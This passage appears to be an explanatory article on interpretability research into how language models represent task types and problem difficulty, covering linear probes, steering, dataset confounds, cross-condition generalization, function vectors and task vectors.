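# How language models represent task types, task properties and problem difficulty

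## What is a task property, and what is it for a model to represent one?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People give these models tasks such as translating a contract, proving an inequality or naming a capital city. Researchers who study task representations look for information about the task itself, as distinct from its subject matter, in the numbers the network computes before it answers.

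An easy algebra problem is to find x when 3x + 5 = 20. A harder one, an example from *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025), is to find how many numbers can be in a collection of positive numbers whose sum is 96, whose squares add up to 144 and whose cubes add up to 216. (The answer is 64, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the three sums are consistent only if every number is 1.5.) An easy programming problem is to write code that prints the largest number in a list. A hard one might be to write code that takes 200,000 towns on a road network without loops and counts, within two seconds, the pairs of towns whose connecting route has a length divisible by seven. The two hard problems share almost no vocabulary, and their solutions look nothing alike, yet most people would call both hard. Does anything inside a model appear for both hard problems and for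 neither of the easy ones?

### Domain, task type and task property

The *domain* of a task is its subject matter. Its *task type* is the kind of operation it requires, whatever the domain. A *task property* is a feature that tasks of many types and domains can share.

| Task | Domain | Task type | Some task properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve 3x + 5 = 20 | Algebra | Solving an equation | Easy, two steps |
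| Count the towns' routes | Programming | Writing code | Hard, many steps |
| Put a standard contract clause into English | Law | Translation | Easy, one accepted answer |
| Put a French poem full of puns into English | Literature | Translation | Hard, many acceptable answers |
| Name the capital of Peru | Geography | Recalling a fact | Easy, no reasoning needed |

These three can in principle vary independently, but they rarely do in the data that researchers use. Proofs come mostly from mathematics, and hard programming problems come mostly from a few contest sites with a house style. The line between type and property also blurs in places. "Multi-step problem" behaves more like a property, because translations, proofs and programs can all need several steps, though one could treat it as a type. The word "hard" also doesn't specify for whom, and this matters a good deal.

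### What goes on inside a model

A model first cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. It then updates these vectors in a series of *layers*. GPT-J, one of the models that Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied, has 28 layers. Each layer contains two sorts of component. *Attention heads* (GPT-J has 16 per layer) carry information from one token's position to another's, while a *multilayer perceptron* transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to what is already there, so for a given token

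$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after layer ℓ, $m_\ell$ is the perceptron's output and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head *j*. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*, and its value for one token at one layer an *activation*. The final tokens of a prompt attract most attention, because the model has to begin its answer from there.

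Individual coordinates of the residual stream don't necessarily mean anything, so much research looks for *directions*, vectors along which activations move as some property increases. This research uses the working assumption that models represent properties as directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Many concepts behave like directions, but researchers have also found some that lie on curves or spread over several subspaces.

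The usual tool for finding a direction is a *linear probe*. A researcher collects activations *h* for problems whose difficulty is known, fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h + b* predicts the difficulty, and then tests the probe on problems left out of the fitting. Lugoloobi and Russell did this for 60 models with problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, which are rated by how human contestants did on them. The probe's ranking of unseen problems had a Spearman correlation of up to 0.88 with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. For problems from the programming site Codeforces, the highest correlation was 0.81. Both figures are the best over many layers and token positions, which inflates them somewhat, but not enough to account for the correlations.

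*Steering*, unlike probing, changes the model's activations. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction to them while the model is running and checks whether the output changes. The direction can come from a probe's weights, or from the average activation on one kind of prompt minus the average on another.

### Structure that nobody trained for

A model encodes a property *spontaneously* when its training includes no label or objective for that property. Researchers can still use labels to fit a probe, because they do so after training and without changing the model's weights. The training text can also include comments about difficulty, such as those in exercise books and forum posts, as long as the model was never scored on judging it.

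Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, shows that such structure can form. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover from its activations whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they added a vector to the activations to flip one square, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Yetman (2025) recounts these experiments in *Representation in large language models*.

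The structure in a modern language model could come from any of three stages of training, so it matters which one produced it. *Pretraining*, the long first stage, rewards only the prediction of the next token and produces a base model. *Instruction tuning* then trains the model on requests paired with good responses. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts problems and is rewarded when it succeeds. This last stage comes closest to giving the model a signal about difficulty, because the problems that rarely earn a reward are the ones that are hard for that model, even though they aren't labeled as hard. Finding a representation of difficulty in a base model is therefore stronger evidence that it arose spontaneously than finding the same representation in a model that has gone through all three stages.

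Lugoloobi and Russell's results on this point differ by subject. For competition mathematics, probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-70B gave a correlation of 0.868 and probes on the instruction-tuned version gave 0.874, so nearly all of the signal was already there after pretraining. For Codeforces the figures were 0.649 and 0.811. Instruction tuning may have strengthened the programming signal, or it may only have moved it to the tokens that were probed, which close a chat-style prompt and are rare in a base model's training data. They also applied reinforcement learning to a small mathematics model and probed it after every step. In that single training run, the mathematics signal was present from the start and stayed stable or grew.

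*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a robot-control model for *task progress*, meaning how much of the job remains. Progress could be decoded from the vision-and-language model on which the robot model is built, before any training on robot data. Decoding worked much better after large-scale robot training, and fine-tuning on particular tasks added little. So a property that is "present after pretraining" can be represented only weakly until later training strengthens it.

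### Readable, shared and used

Machine-learning researchers use "representation" for almost anything a network computes between input and output. Yetman proposes a stricter definition, under which an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. The first condition is weak, since it requires only that knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature, however slightly.

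For task properties, it helps to distinguish three claims of increasing strength. A property is *readable* if a probe can recover it from activations. It is *shared* if the model encodes it in the same way across several domains, so that a probe fitted on algebra also ranks programming problems by that property. It is *used* if the model's behaviour depends on that shared encoding. Yetman's conditions do not mention domains, but one of his arguments bears on them. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding had defined representation relative to a particular task, and Yetman objects that this is too narrow. He argues that a map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets between any two points in the city, not just from the station to one shopping centre.

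Probes can read a property in two subjects even if the model represents it differently in each. For example, activations might move along one direction as algebra gets harder and along a second, perpendicular direction as programming gets harder. Each subject's own probe would then rank that subject's problems perfectly, but the algebra probe would give every programming problem the same score. Lugoloobi and Russell's two correlations are as consistent with this as with a shared representation, because they come from separate probes. Probes for truth have failed to generalize in a similar way. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose experiment Yetman discusses, fitted probes to a LLaMA model's activations that distinguished true statements from false ones with 72% to 97% accuracy. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes did far worse, and some did worse than chance. They had detected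 something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences.

A model may also represent a property in the same way across tasks without using that representation. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that one probe for task progress also worked on tasks it had not been fitted on. They then shifted the activations at the model's first layer to indicate that the robot was further along by a fifth of the task. The readings of probes at later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those of the later stage. The researchers conclude that nobody can steer the model by its progress signal, but their test does not support so broad a claim. A probe at that same first layer had given nearly the same readings when the instruction named a different object, so it was tracking only the camera images. They did find a probe deeper in the network that was sensitive to the instruction,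 and shifting the activations along its direction might have had a different effect.

The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists several assumptions that need scrutiny, including one that early users of probes often made, that a linear probe is simple enough to find only features the network itself uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this assumption in detail for a truth probe on the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the activations into 16,384 recurring components and ranked them both by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's True-or-False answer was to them. Only 12 components were in the top 100 of both lists. Deleting components that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers. Deleting the same number that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, compared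 with 1% for random components. The probe's direction as a whole does influence this model, but most of the components that best match a direction can have little effect on the answer.

Steering results need careful interpretation, whether the steering works or not. Failed steering is weaker evidence that a model doesn't use some information than successful steering is that it does. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) describes language models in which probes could recover geometric relations from the activations. Pushing the activations along the difference between "no constraint" and "parallel" produced the intended change of answer in at most 7% of cases, no better than pushing in random directions. The models may still use the information. As Barez and colleagues point out, a model may carry the same information by several routes, so that interfering with one of them changes nothing.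 Steering may also disturb other computation. In a study of medical question answering, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), 88% of the signal along the steering direction overlapped with computation the task needed, and erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

In one successful intervention, Todd and colleagues averaged the outputs of ten attention heads in GPT-J over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving a word's opposite, and added the resulting vector to prompts with no demonstrations. This raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. The result is causal evidence about simple task types. It doesn't settle anything about difficulty, but it sets a standard for showing that a model uses a representation.

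### Many cues, or one variable?

A sceptic can accept every probe result above and still deny that models represent difficulty. Harder algebra contest problems tend to be longer, with more conditions and rarer terms, and hard programming problems come with large input limits and tight time limits. A model has to encode these cues to predict text well, whether or not it represents difficulty. A linear probe could then rank problems fairly well by adding up the cues with a learned weight for each. On this account, the weighted sum exists only in the probe. Success across domains need not refute this account, since some cues, such as length, are common to both subjects.

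Yetman gives an example that supports the sceptic. Maha has to drive from work to her children's school, a route she has never taken before, and she gets there. She may have used a map, or she may have taken every right turn in a town where that happens to lead to the school. We can't tell which from her arrival alone. The language model BERT used a shortcut like the second when judging whether one sentence follows from another. It tended to answer yes whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first, which worked on the common test sets but failed on one designed to expose this shortcut.

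But showing that the model uses cues is not enough to prove the sceptic right, since people judge difficulty from cues too. Yetman notes that early visual cortex responds directly to patterns on the retina, and the brain still processes that activity as information about objects. The two accounts differ on whether the model itself combines the cues into a single quantity that its later computation depends on. They make different predictions about problems that are hard but don't look it. The puzzle of the three sums, for example, takes two lines to state and mentions only addition and powers. A model that has only a collection of surface cues should represent it as similar to 3x + 5 = 20, whereas a model with a variable that tracks difficulty should represent it as similar to the problem of the towns and their roads.

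## How can an abstract representation be told from a cue in the wording?

No single experiment can show whether a difficulty probe detects a quantity the model has computed or only adds up surface cues, so researchers run a series of tests that each rule out some explanations.

### Predicting from the text alone

The easiest check is to predict the property from the text without using the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compares its difficulty probes with two such baselines. One uses only the problem's word count. The other uses *TF-IDF*, a standard way to turn a text into a list of word weights. A word's weight rises with how often it occurs in the text and falls with how many texts in the collection contain it, so in a set of maths problems "number" gets a low weight and "tetrahedron" a high one. The researchers tuned the baselines and probes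 in the same way and scored each once on held-out problems.

If a baseline that uses only word counts predicts difficulty as well as a probe does, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes did better than TF-IDF, a baseline of this kind, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty against 0.72 to 0.74. But such a gap doesn't establish an abstract representation, because everything a probe finds in a model's activations was already in the text in some form. TF-IDF treats "integer" and "whole number" as unrelated, whereas a language model tends to give them similar activations. The probes were trained on only 640 competition problems, and with so few, they might have done better just because they could generalize across synonyms. A stricter baseline would be a probe on a much smaller model that handles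 synonyms but can't solve the problems.

A probe can also appear to succeed when it has found nothing. With thousands of weights and fewer training problems, it can usually fit any labels on the training set, even random ones. Researchers therefore score probes on new problems, and they also repeat the procedure with shuffled labels to see what score luck alone produces. Zeng and Wang (2026) ran this shuffled-label test in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, a study of models that had to infer a hidden rule. The shuffled run should include every choice that the real one did. If a researcher tries 30 layers and five token positions and reports the best of the 150 scores, that score will probably beat chance even when the labels are random.

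Shuffling the labels rules out only luck and overfitting. It breaks the labels' link to problem length as well as to difficulty, so a probe that uses only length will also pass this test.

### Why pooled data can't show a shared code

A probe that beats the text baselines and the shuffled labels on a mixture of maths and programming problems may still be using two unrelated signals, one for each domain. To illustrate, suppose a toy model's activations have three coordinates, with an easy maths problem at (0,0,0) and an easy programming problem at (3,0,0), so that the first coordinate encodes the domain. In each domain, subtracting the easy problem's activations from the hard problem's gives the difficulty direction. The cosine of two directions *u* and *v* is *u·v* divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 if the directions are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular.

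| | Hard maths | Hard code | Difficulty direction in maths | Difficulty direction in code | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | (0,1,0) | (3,1,0) | (0,1,0) | (0,1,0) | 1 |
| Case B | (0,1,0) | (3,0,1) | (0,1,0) | (0,0,1) | 0 |

A probe trained on the two maths problems classifies a problem as hard if its second coordinate is above 0.5. In case A it also classifies both code problems correctly. In case B the second coordinate is 0 for both code problems, so the probe classifies both as easy and does no better than guessing.

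A pooled probe, trained on all four problems, can separate easy from hard perfectly in case B. The weights (0,1,1) give both easy problems a score of 0 and both hard problems a score of 1. A pooled probe is also perfect in case A, so we can't tell from its success whether the domains share a code. Testing it on new maths and code problems doesn't help, because they will fall near the same four points.

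Testing the probe on a domain outside its training data does distinguish the two cases. It also rules out cues peculiar to one subject. A probe fitted on maths can't have learned to detect tight time limits, because maths problems don't state any. Cues common to both subjects, such as length, can still carry over, so the text baselines should be tested in the same way. If a word count fitted on maths ranks code problems as well as the probe does, the shared signal may just be length.

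Real models can also fall between the two cases. If hard code were at (3,1,1), the cosine would be about 0.71 and the maths probe would still classify every problem correctly. Maths and code would share one component of difficulty, and code would have a second component specific to it.

### Two measures from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings from brain cells. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, called a variable abstract if a linear decoder for it also works under conditions left out of its training. A *condition* is a combination of values, such as "hard and code". They named the resulting score *cross-condition generalization performance*, or CCGP:

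$$\mathrm{CCGP}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{acc}(f_s,T_s)$$

Here *S* is the set of ways to divide the conditions into training and test conditions, $f_s$ is the linear classifier fitted on the training conditions of division *s*, and acc is its accuracy on the test conditions $T_s$. If each division leaves out one whole domain, CCGP for difficulty is 1 in case A and 0.5 in case B. Zeng and Wang had eight conditions and looked at variables that split them into two groups of four. They trained on three conditions from each group, tested on the remaining two, and averaged the accuracy over all 16 such divisions.

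The *parallelism score* measures the directions themselves. Let $p_1,\dots,p_m$ be the conditions on one side of the variable and $n_1,\dots,n_m$ those on the other, and let $\mu$ be the average activation in a condition. A pairing $\pi$ matches each condition on one side with one on the other and gives *m* difference vectors:

$$v_i^{\pi}=\mu(p_i)-\mu(n_{\pi(i)}),\qquad \mathrm{PS}=\max_{\pi}\ \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\left(v_i^{\pi},v_j^{\pi}\right)$$

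The score is the average cosine between difference vectors, using the pairing that gives the highest average. With four conditions on each side, there are 24 possible pairings. In the toy model, the best pairing matches easy with hard within each domain, and the score is 1 in case A and 0 in case B.

Choosing the best pairing raises the score even when nothing is shared, so the comparison with chance has to account for this increase. Zeng and Wang shuffled the coordinates of the activations, using a different shuffle for each condition, and recomputed both measures. This keeps the numbers within each condition but destroys any direction the conditions share.

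Bernardi and colleagues checked the measures on a small neural network they had trained to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four, and a linear decoder could recover every one of them from the network's last hidden layer with accuracy close to 1. Ordinary decoding would therefore suggest that the network represents all 35 variables. CCGP and the parallelism score differed clearly from chance only for the two variables the network had been trained to report.

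The same gap appeared in the brains of two monkeys doing a task with two sets of rules that switched without warning. After a picture came up, a decoder applied to cells in one prefrontal area identified the current rules with about 90% accuracy, but CCGP was at chance. Those cells encoded the rules in a form closer to case B than to case A.

The two measures usually agree, but not always. Suppose easy code sits at (3,2,0) and hard code at (3,3,0). The difficulty directions are still parallel, so the parallelism score is still 1, but a maths probe with its threshold at 0.5 classifies both code problems as hard. This could happen if every problem on the programming site were harder than every problem in the maths set. The probe would still rank the code problems correctly, so for a graded property like difficulty, it makes sense to report a ranking measure within the new domain (a Spearman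 correlation or an AUROC) alongside accuracy.

### When all the hard problems come from one place

A transfer test can also miss a shared representation that exists. In case A, the model has a perfectly shared difficulty direction. If a researcher's easy problems all come from a maths textbook and the hard ones all come from a programming contest, the training data are (0,0,0), labeled easy, and (3,1,0), labeled hard. The standard linear classifier, which puts its boundary halfway between the two points, has weights (3,1,0) and a threshold of 5. It depends mostly on the first coordinate, which encodes the domain. A hard maths problem at (0,1,0) scores 1, so the probe labels it easy. An easy programming problem at (3,0,0) scores 9, so the probe labels it hard. Both labels are wrong, so the test fails to detect the shared direction.

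If all the hard items come from one benchmark, a "difficulty" probe may be detecting that benchmark's subject, formatting or recurring phrases. This is the *dataset confound*. The probe will still score well on new items from the same sources, so testing on them won't reveal the problem.

Researchers can keep a difficulty probe from relying on a problem's source by including easy and hard items from every source, so that the source no longer predicts the label. They can then leave out each source in turn, training the probe on the others and testing it on the one left out. Scoring the probe within each source is a quick check. A probe that has learned only to recognize the source will separate textbook problems from contest problems, but it won't be able to rank the contest problems by difficulty.

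### A direction that held across tasks but not across instructions

A *leave-one-task-out* test checks whether a probe transfers across task types. The researcher fits the probe on all the types but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each type. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, and their result is a reason to be cautious about directions that look promising.

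Researchers wanted to predict whether a model would comply with a simple instruction that a program can check, such as keeping certain words out of a résumé. They used five types of instruction: include given keywords, avoid given keywords, use a keyword a set number of times, leave placeholders, and end with a given sentence. They paired every type with the same 100 writing tasks, so the writing task can't indicate the type of instruction. This guards against one form of the dataset confound.

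Heo and colleagues found that linear probes applied at the end of the prompt predicted compliance on unseen tasks with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88 across four chat models. When they left a whole type of instruction out of training, the averages fell to between 0.50 and 0.56, close to guessing. To check whether four training types were too few, they repeated the experiment with 25 types and 20 tasks for each, but the probes still failed to generalize. They conclude that the models have no global direction for following instructions, though they showed only that their linear probes did not find one.

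The high scores on unseen tasks may also make the probes look better than they are. Models comply with some types of instruction more often than others, so a probe fitted on all five types together could score fairly well by recognizing the instruction type. Phi-3-mini, the model with the highest score, complied with the keyword-frequency instruction every time. Using the same writing tasks for every type does not rule this out, because success rates still differ between types.

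A leave-one-out test is also less strict when the left-out type is similar to the remaining ones. Results were best when the left-out type was the instruction to include keywords, with an AUROC of 0.68 in two of the models. That instruction closely resembles two that remained, the instructions to avoid keywords and to count them.

Heo and colleagues then tested what the direction tracks. They took 20 prompts that forbid certain keywords and changed them in three ways: using a task more familiar to the model, making the instruction easier, or rewording the prompt without changing its meaning. For each kind of change, they made five altered versions of each prompt. They measured the average shift in the model's representation from the original prompt to the altered versions, then took the cosine between this shift and the compliance direction. The shift from rewording aligned more closely with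 the direction than the shifts from changing familiarity or difficulty. The test covered only two models and one type of instruction, and because GPT-4 did all the rewording, the shift may partly reflect GPT-4's style. But the result fits with the failure to transfer. A direction can predict success on many varied tasks and still reflect the prompt's phrasing more than the task's difficulty.

The same method would work for difficulty, with any probe. If rewording a problem changes the probe's score as much as replacing it with a harder problem does, the probe is detecting the wording.

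### Changing the activations, with a fair comparison

All the tests so far measure what a probe can read from a network's activations. Steering tests whether changing those activations affects the output. Pushing them in almost any direction will change the output somewhat, so the effect needs to be compared with that of another direction, usually a random one.

When Heo and colleagues steered along their compliance direction, the compliance rate rose by two to six percentage points in all four models. Steering along random directions lowered it in all four. In Phi-3-mini, the rate was 71% without steering, 74% with the compliance direction and 63% with random directions. Eight of the 11 points between the last two figures therefore come from the random directions lowering the rate, so the compliance direction needs to be compared with the unsteered model as well as with random directions.

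The random push should be as long as the real one, since a longer push disturbs the model more whatever its direction. Even this *equal-norm* comparison is lenient, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to everything the model might use. In a space with 4,096 coordinates, its cosine with any direction fixed in advance is typically about 0.016. A larger effect from the real push shows that the chosen direction matters to the output, but not that it carries the property in question. A more demanding comparison for difficulty would use an equally long push along a direction for problem length, or along one that separates two benchmarks.

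The same reasoning applies when researchers change the prompt instead of the activations. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a verified list of the reachable states in a planning problem, and accuracy rose by 13 to 15 percentage points. Irrelevant filler of matching length had no effect, and in one model a list that supported the wrong answer lowered accuracy by 22.8 points. The changes in accuracy therefore came from the list's content rather than the added length.

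Steering alone doesn't separate an abstract representation from a cue, because a model may also respond to cues in the wording. For example, if compliance depends on phrasing, pushing the activations toward those of a well-phrased prompt should raise compliance. Steering is more informative when combined with transfer. If a difficulty direction fitted only on maths has the expected effect on how a model handles code, and a length direction doesn't, neither length nor a cue found only in maths problems can explain the result.

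### Clusters found without labels

Some researchers group the activations with an algorithm, without using labels, and then look at what the members of each group have in common. This removes the risk of fitting a probe to the answer they hope for, but most clustering algorithms return groups for any data, and the groups follow the largest differences. In case A, the domains are three units apart, while easy and hard problems are only one unit apart, so an algorithm set to find two groups will separate maths from code. This would not show that the model lacks a shared representation of difficulty.

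In Bernardi and colleagues' study of real neurons, an analysis that looked only for clusters would have found abstract representations of the rules in force only in the hippocampus. CCGP and the parallelism score showed that two prefrontal areas also represented the rules abstractly just before a picture appeared, although these representations didn't form clusters.

Visible groups in a plot of activations can also mislead. Heo and colleagues plotted a model's activations along the two directions in which they varied most. Prompts that led to compliance separated from prompts that didn't, even on unseen tasks, but the probes failed on new types of instruction.

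Clusters therefore need much the same controls as probes. Grouping the texts by TF-IDF weights shows whether vocabulary alone would produce the same clusters, and removing one benchmark at a time shows whether the clusters depend on any one of them. Researchers can also shuffle the labels they use to interpret the clusters. Huang and colleagues ran permutation tests of this sort after finding that two separate abilities best explained which planning questions models got right, though they analyzed the models' scores rather than their activations.

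### What a failed probe leaves open

A linear probe can also miss a property because of how the representations are arranged. If the easy problems stay where they were and hard maths stays at (0,1,0), but hard code is at (3,−1,0), then difficulty raises the second coordinate in maths and lowers it in code. A linear probe can separate hard problems from easy ones perfectly within each domain, but no single linear probe can do so across both, because the midpoint of the two hard problems is also the midpoint of the two easy ones. A rule that used the absolute value of the second coordinate would classify all four correctly.

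Such reversals occur in brains. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a decoder trained to tell left from right for the subject's own position on a screen was correct only 32% of the time for one of the other objects on the screen, reliably worse than guessing. The researchers interpret this as the same axis reversed. A CCGP well below 0.5 is thus a sign of related structure, and averaging it with scores above 0.5 would hide this.

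Lugoloobi and colleagues found that how well a probe predicts a language model's success can depend on the probe's form. They tried to predict whether the most common of five answers from GPT-OSS-20B, in its high-reasoning setting, would be correct. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64, while a small neural network used as a probe reached 0.76. But the neural network probe did worse at predicting how often the same model would succeed on competition problems, with a correlation of 0.11 against 0.40 for the linear probe.

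A probe's score also depends on where in the text it is applied. Heo and colleagues' compliance probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88 at the end of the prompt, but only between 0.54 and 0.58 halfway through the response. If they had probed only halfway through the response, they might have concluded that the models barely encode compliance.

However, a flexible enough probe can itself compute a property from the words that the activations preserve, so its success is weaker evidence that the model has computed that property. Researchers therefore usually start with a linear probe, even though its failures are hard to interpret.

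## How does a model represent the task it has been asked to do?

A user can give a language model a task without describing it, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. After "old → young, big → small, fast →", a capable model continues with "slow", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Researchers call this *in-context learning* and call the worked examples *demonstrations*. The model's weights don't change, so whatever it has learned about the task from the demonstrations must be in its activations.

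In-context learning also makes it easy to change the task while keeping the input the same. The word "fast" can follow demonstrations of antonyms, French translation or capitalization. In 2023, two groups independently tried to transfer the task information from one prompt to another that had no demonstrations.

### Building a function vector

Todd and colleagues looked for this information in the attention heads, which carry it from the demonstrations to the final token. For GPT-J, their procedure was as follows:

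1. For each task, run the model on 100 prompts with ten demonstrations and a new query, using only prompts that it answers correctly. Average each head's output at the final token.
2. Write 25 more prompts for the task and shuffle the answers in them, so that "old" might now come with "small". The demonstrations no longer show a consistent rule.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
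4. Do this for all 448 heads, average each head's gain over the prompts and over 18 tasks, and keep the ten heads with the largest gains.
5. Add up the average outputs of those ten heads for the task in question. This sum is the task's *function vector*. Add it to the residual stream at the final token of a new prompt.

Let $P_t$ be the correctly answered prompts for task *t*, $\tilde p$ a shuffled prompt, and $f(p)[y]$ the probability that the model gives to the correct answer *y* after prompt *p*. The average output of head *j* in layer ℓ and the gain from restoring it are

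$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}=\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t}a_{\ell j}(p),\qquad \mathrm{gain}_{\ell j}(\tilde p)=f\big(\tilde p\mid a_{\ell j}:=\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]$$

and with $\mathcal A$ as the set of chosen heads, the function vector and its use are

$$v_t=\sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal A}\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j},\qquad h'_\ell=h_\ell+v_t$$

The chosen heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. Shuffling the answers also makes the selection of heads stricter. A shuffled prompt about capitals still contains many capitals, so restoring a head that carries only the kind of answer wanted should add little.

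Todd and colleagues also tested larger models, again without demonstrations, on the six tasks where GPT-J had averaged 57.5% with the vectors. The vectors raised accuracy from 6.7% to 57.1% in GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 (70 billion). On 34 further tasks, accuracy with the vectors was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2. These figures are percentages of the queries that the model could answer with ten demonstrations. Accuracy also varied widely by task. In GPT-J, it was 83% for naming capitals but only 20% for putting verbs into the past tense. The vectors' effect also varies with the format of the new prompt.

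### Is the vector just a list of likely answers?

A function vector for capitals might only make the names of capitals more likely, leaving the model to pick the one that goes with the country in the prompt. Todd and colleagues found some support for this when they converted GPT-J's vectors directly into word predictions. The capitals vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the past-tense vector gave past-tense verbs. However, the vector for translation into French gave nonsense.

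They then constructed new vectors that favored the same words as the originals. A vector that matched the antonym vector's top 100 words gave antonyms 4.8% of the time, against 48.2% for the original. For capitals the figures were 58.1% and 83.2%, so favoring a list of likely answers produces much of the effect for that task. Vectors that matched the predictions for all of the roughly 50,000 words in the vocabulary did better on antonyms (39.6%) and nearly as well as the original on French (42.0% against 44.7%). These full-vocabulary results are weaker evidence for the list account than they seem, because matching 50,000 probabilities fixes most of a vector with only a few thousand coordinates, so the new vector may be close to the old one.

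Antonyms also allow a short proof that the vector isn't a fixed shift from one word's meaning to another's. If adding *v* to the vector for "big" gave the vector for "small", then adding *v* to "small" would have to give "big":

$$w+v=w',\quad w'+v=w\ \Rightarrow\ 2v=0$$

So *v* would be zero and the two words would be the same. But a single function vector does produce antonyms in both directions, so later layers must use it in a way that depends on the input. This fits with the finding that adding the vector has the largest effect in the early and middle layers and almost none in the late ones, where too little computation remains to carry out the task.

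In classification tasks, more of the effect of demonstrations may come from showing the model which answer words to use. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, studied tasks such as labeling film reviews "positive" or "negative". To label reviews correctly, a model's activations for the two kinds of review must be separable, and the direction separating them must line up with the direction that makes one label more likely than the other. Demonstrations barely improved the separation. The gain in accuracy came mostly from better alignment in the middle and late layers. This suggests that a model already distinguishes positive reviews from negative ones, and that demonstrations mainly connect that distinction to the answer words.

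### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors have parts that correspond to parts of a task, it should be possible to combine them. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task was to copy the first item, another to copy the last, and a third to give the capital of the first. From these they built a vector for a fourth task, giving the capital of the last:

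$$v^{*}_{\text{last, capital}}=v_{\text{last, copy}}+v_{\text{first, capital}}-v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

This composition is exact if switching from "first" to "last" changes the vector in the same direction and by the same length whether the model has to copy the item or name its capital. The table compares the model's accuracy when it is given ten demonstrations, a function vector extracted from the combined task, or the composed vector.

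| Task on the last item | GPT-J: demonstrations | Own vector | Composed | Llama 2 70B: demonstrations | Own vector | Composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Capitalize the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% | 67% | 60% | 68% |
| Put into the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |

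Composition can thus outperform even the demonstrations, but it doesn't improve steadily with model size. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the composed vector for capitals scored 37%, half the score of the task's own vector. Translation fails in both models, but in Llama 2 70B the task's own vector fails too, so the failure there isn't specific to composition. Where composition succeeds, the model seems to represent which item to use separately from what to do with it.

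### Task vectors

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) used a simpler method. The researchers ran a model on demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and took the whole activation at the last arrow after some middle layer *L*. They called this activation the *task vector*. They then ran the model on a real query and an arrow, without demonstrations, and replaced the arrow's activation at layer *L* with the task vector. The dummy query ensures that the vector can't contain the answer to the real query.

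They tested 18 tasks with one-token answers on seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families. With the task vector in place of demonstrations, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations, compared with 10% to 20% with neither. In a second experiment, they left the demonstrations in the prompt and inserted the vector for a conflicting task. With demonstrations of the past tense and the vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the model followed the vector in 77% and 78% of cases. The vector therefore largely overrides demonstrations of a different task.

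This success is surprising because Todd and colleagues had tried something similar in GPT-J. They added the average activation at the final token to prompts without demonstrations and reached only 9.5%. One difference is that Hendel and colleagues replaced the activation instead of adding to it. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, suggest that replacement may help because it also removes what the earlier layers computed for the prompt. A task vector is also less selective than a function vector, because it contains everything in the residual stream at that token, including information about the dummy query and the format.

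### Information that is present throughout but works only at certain tokens

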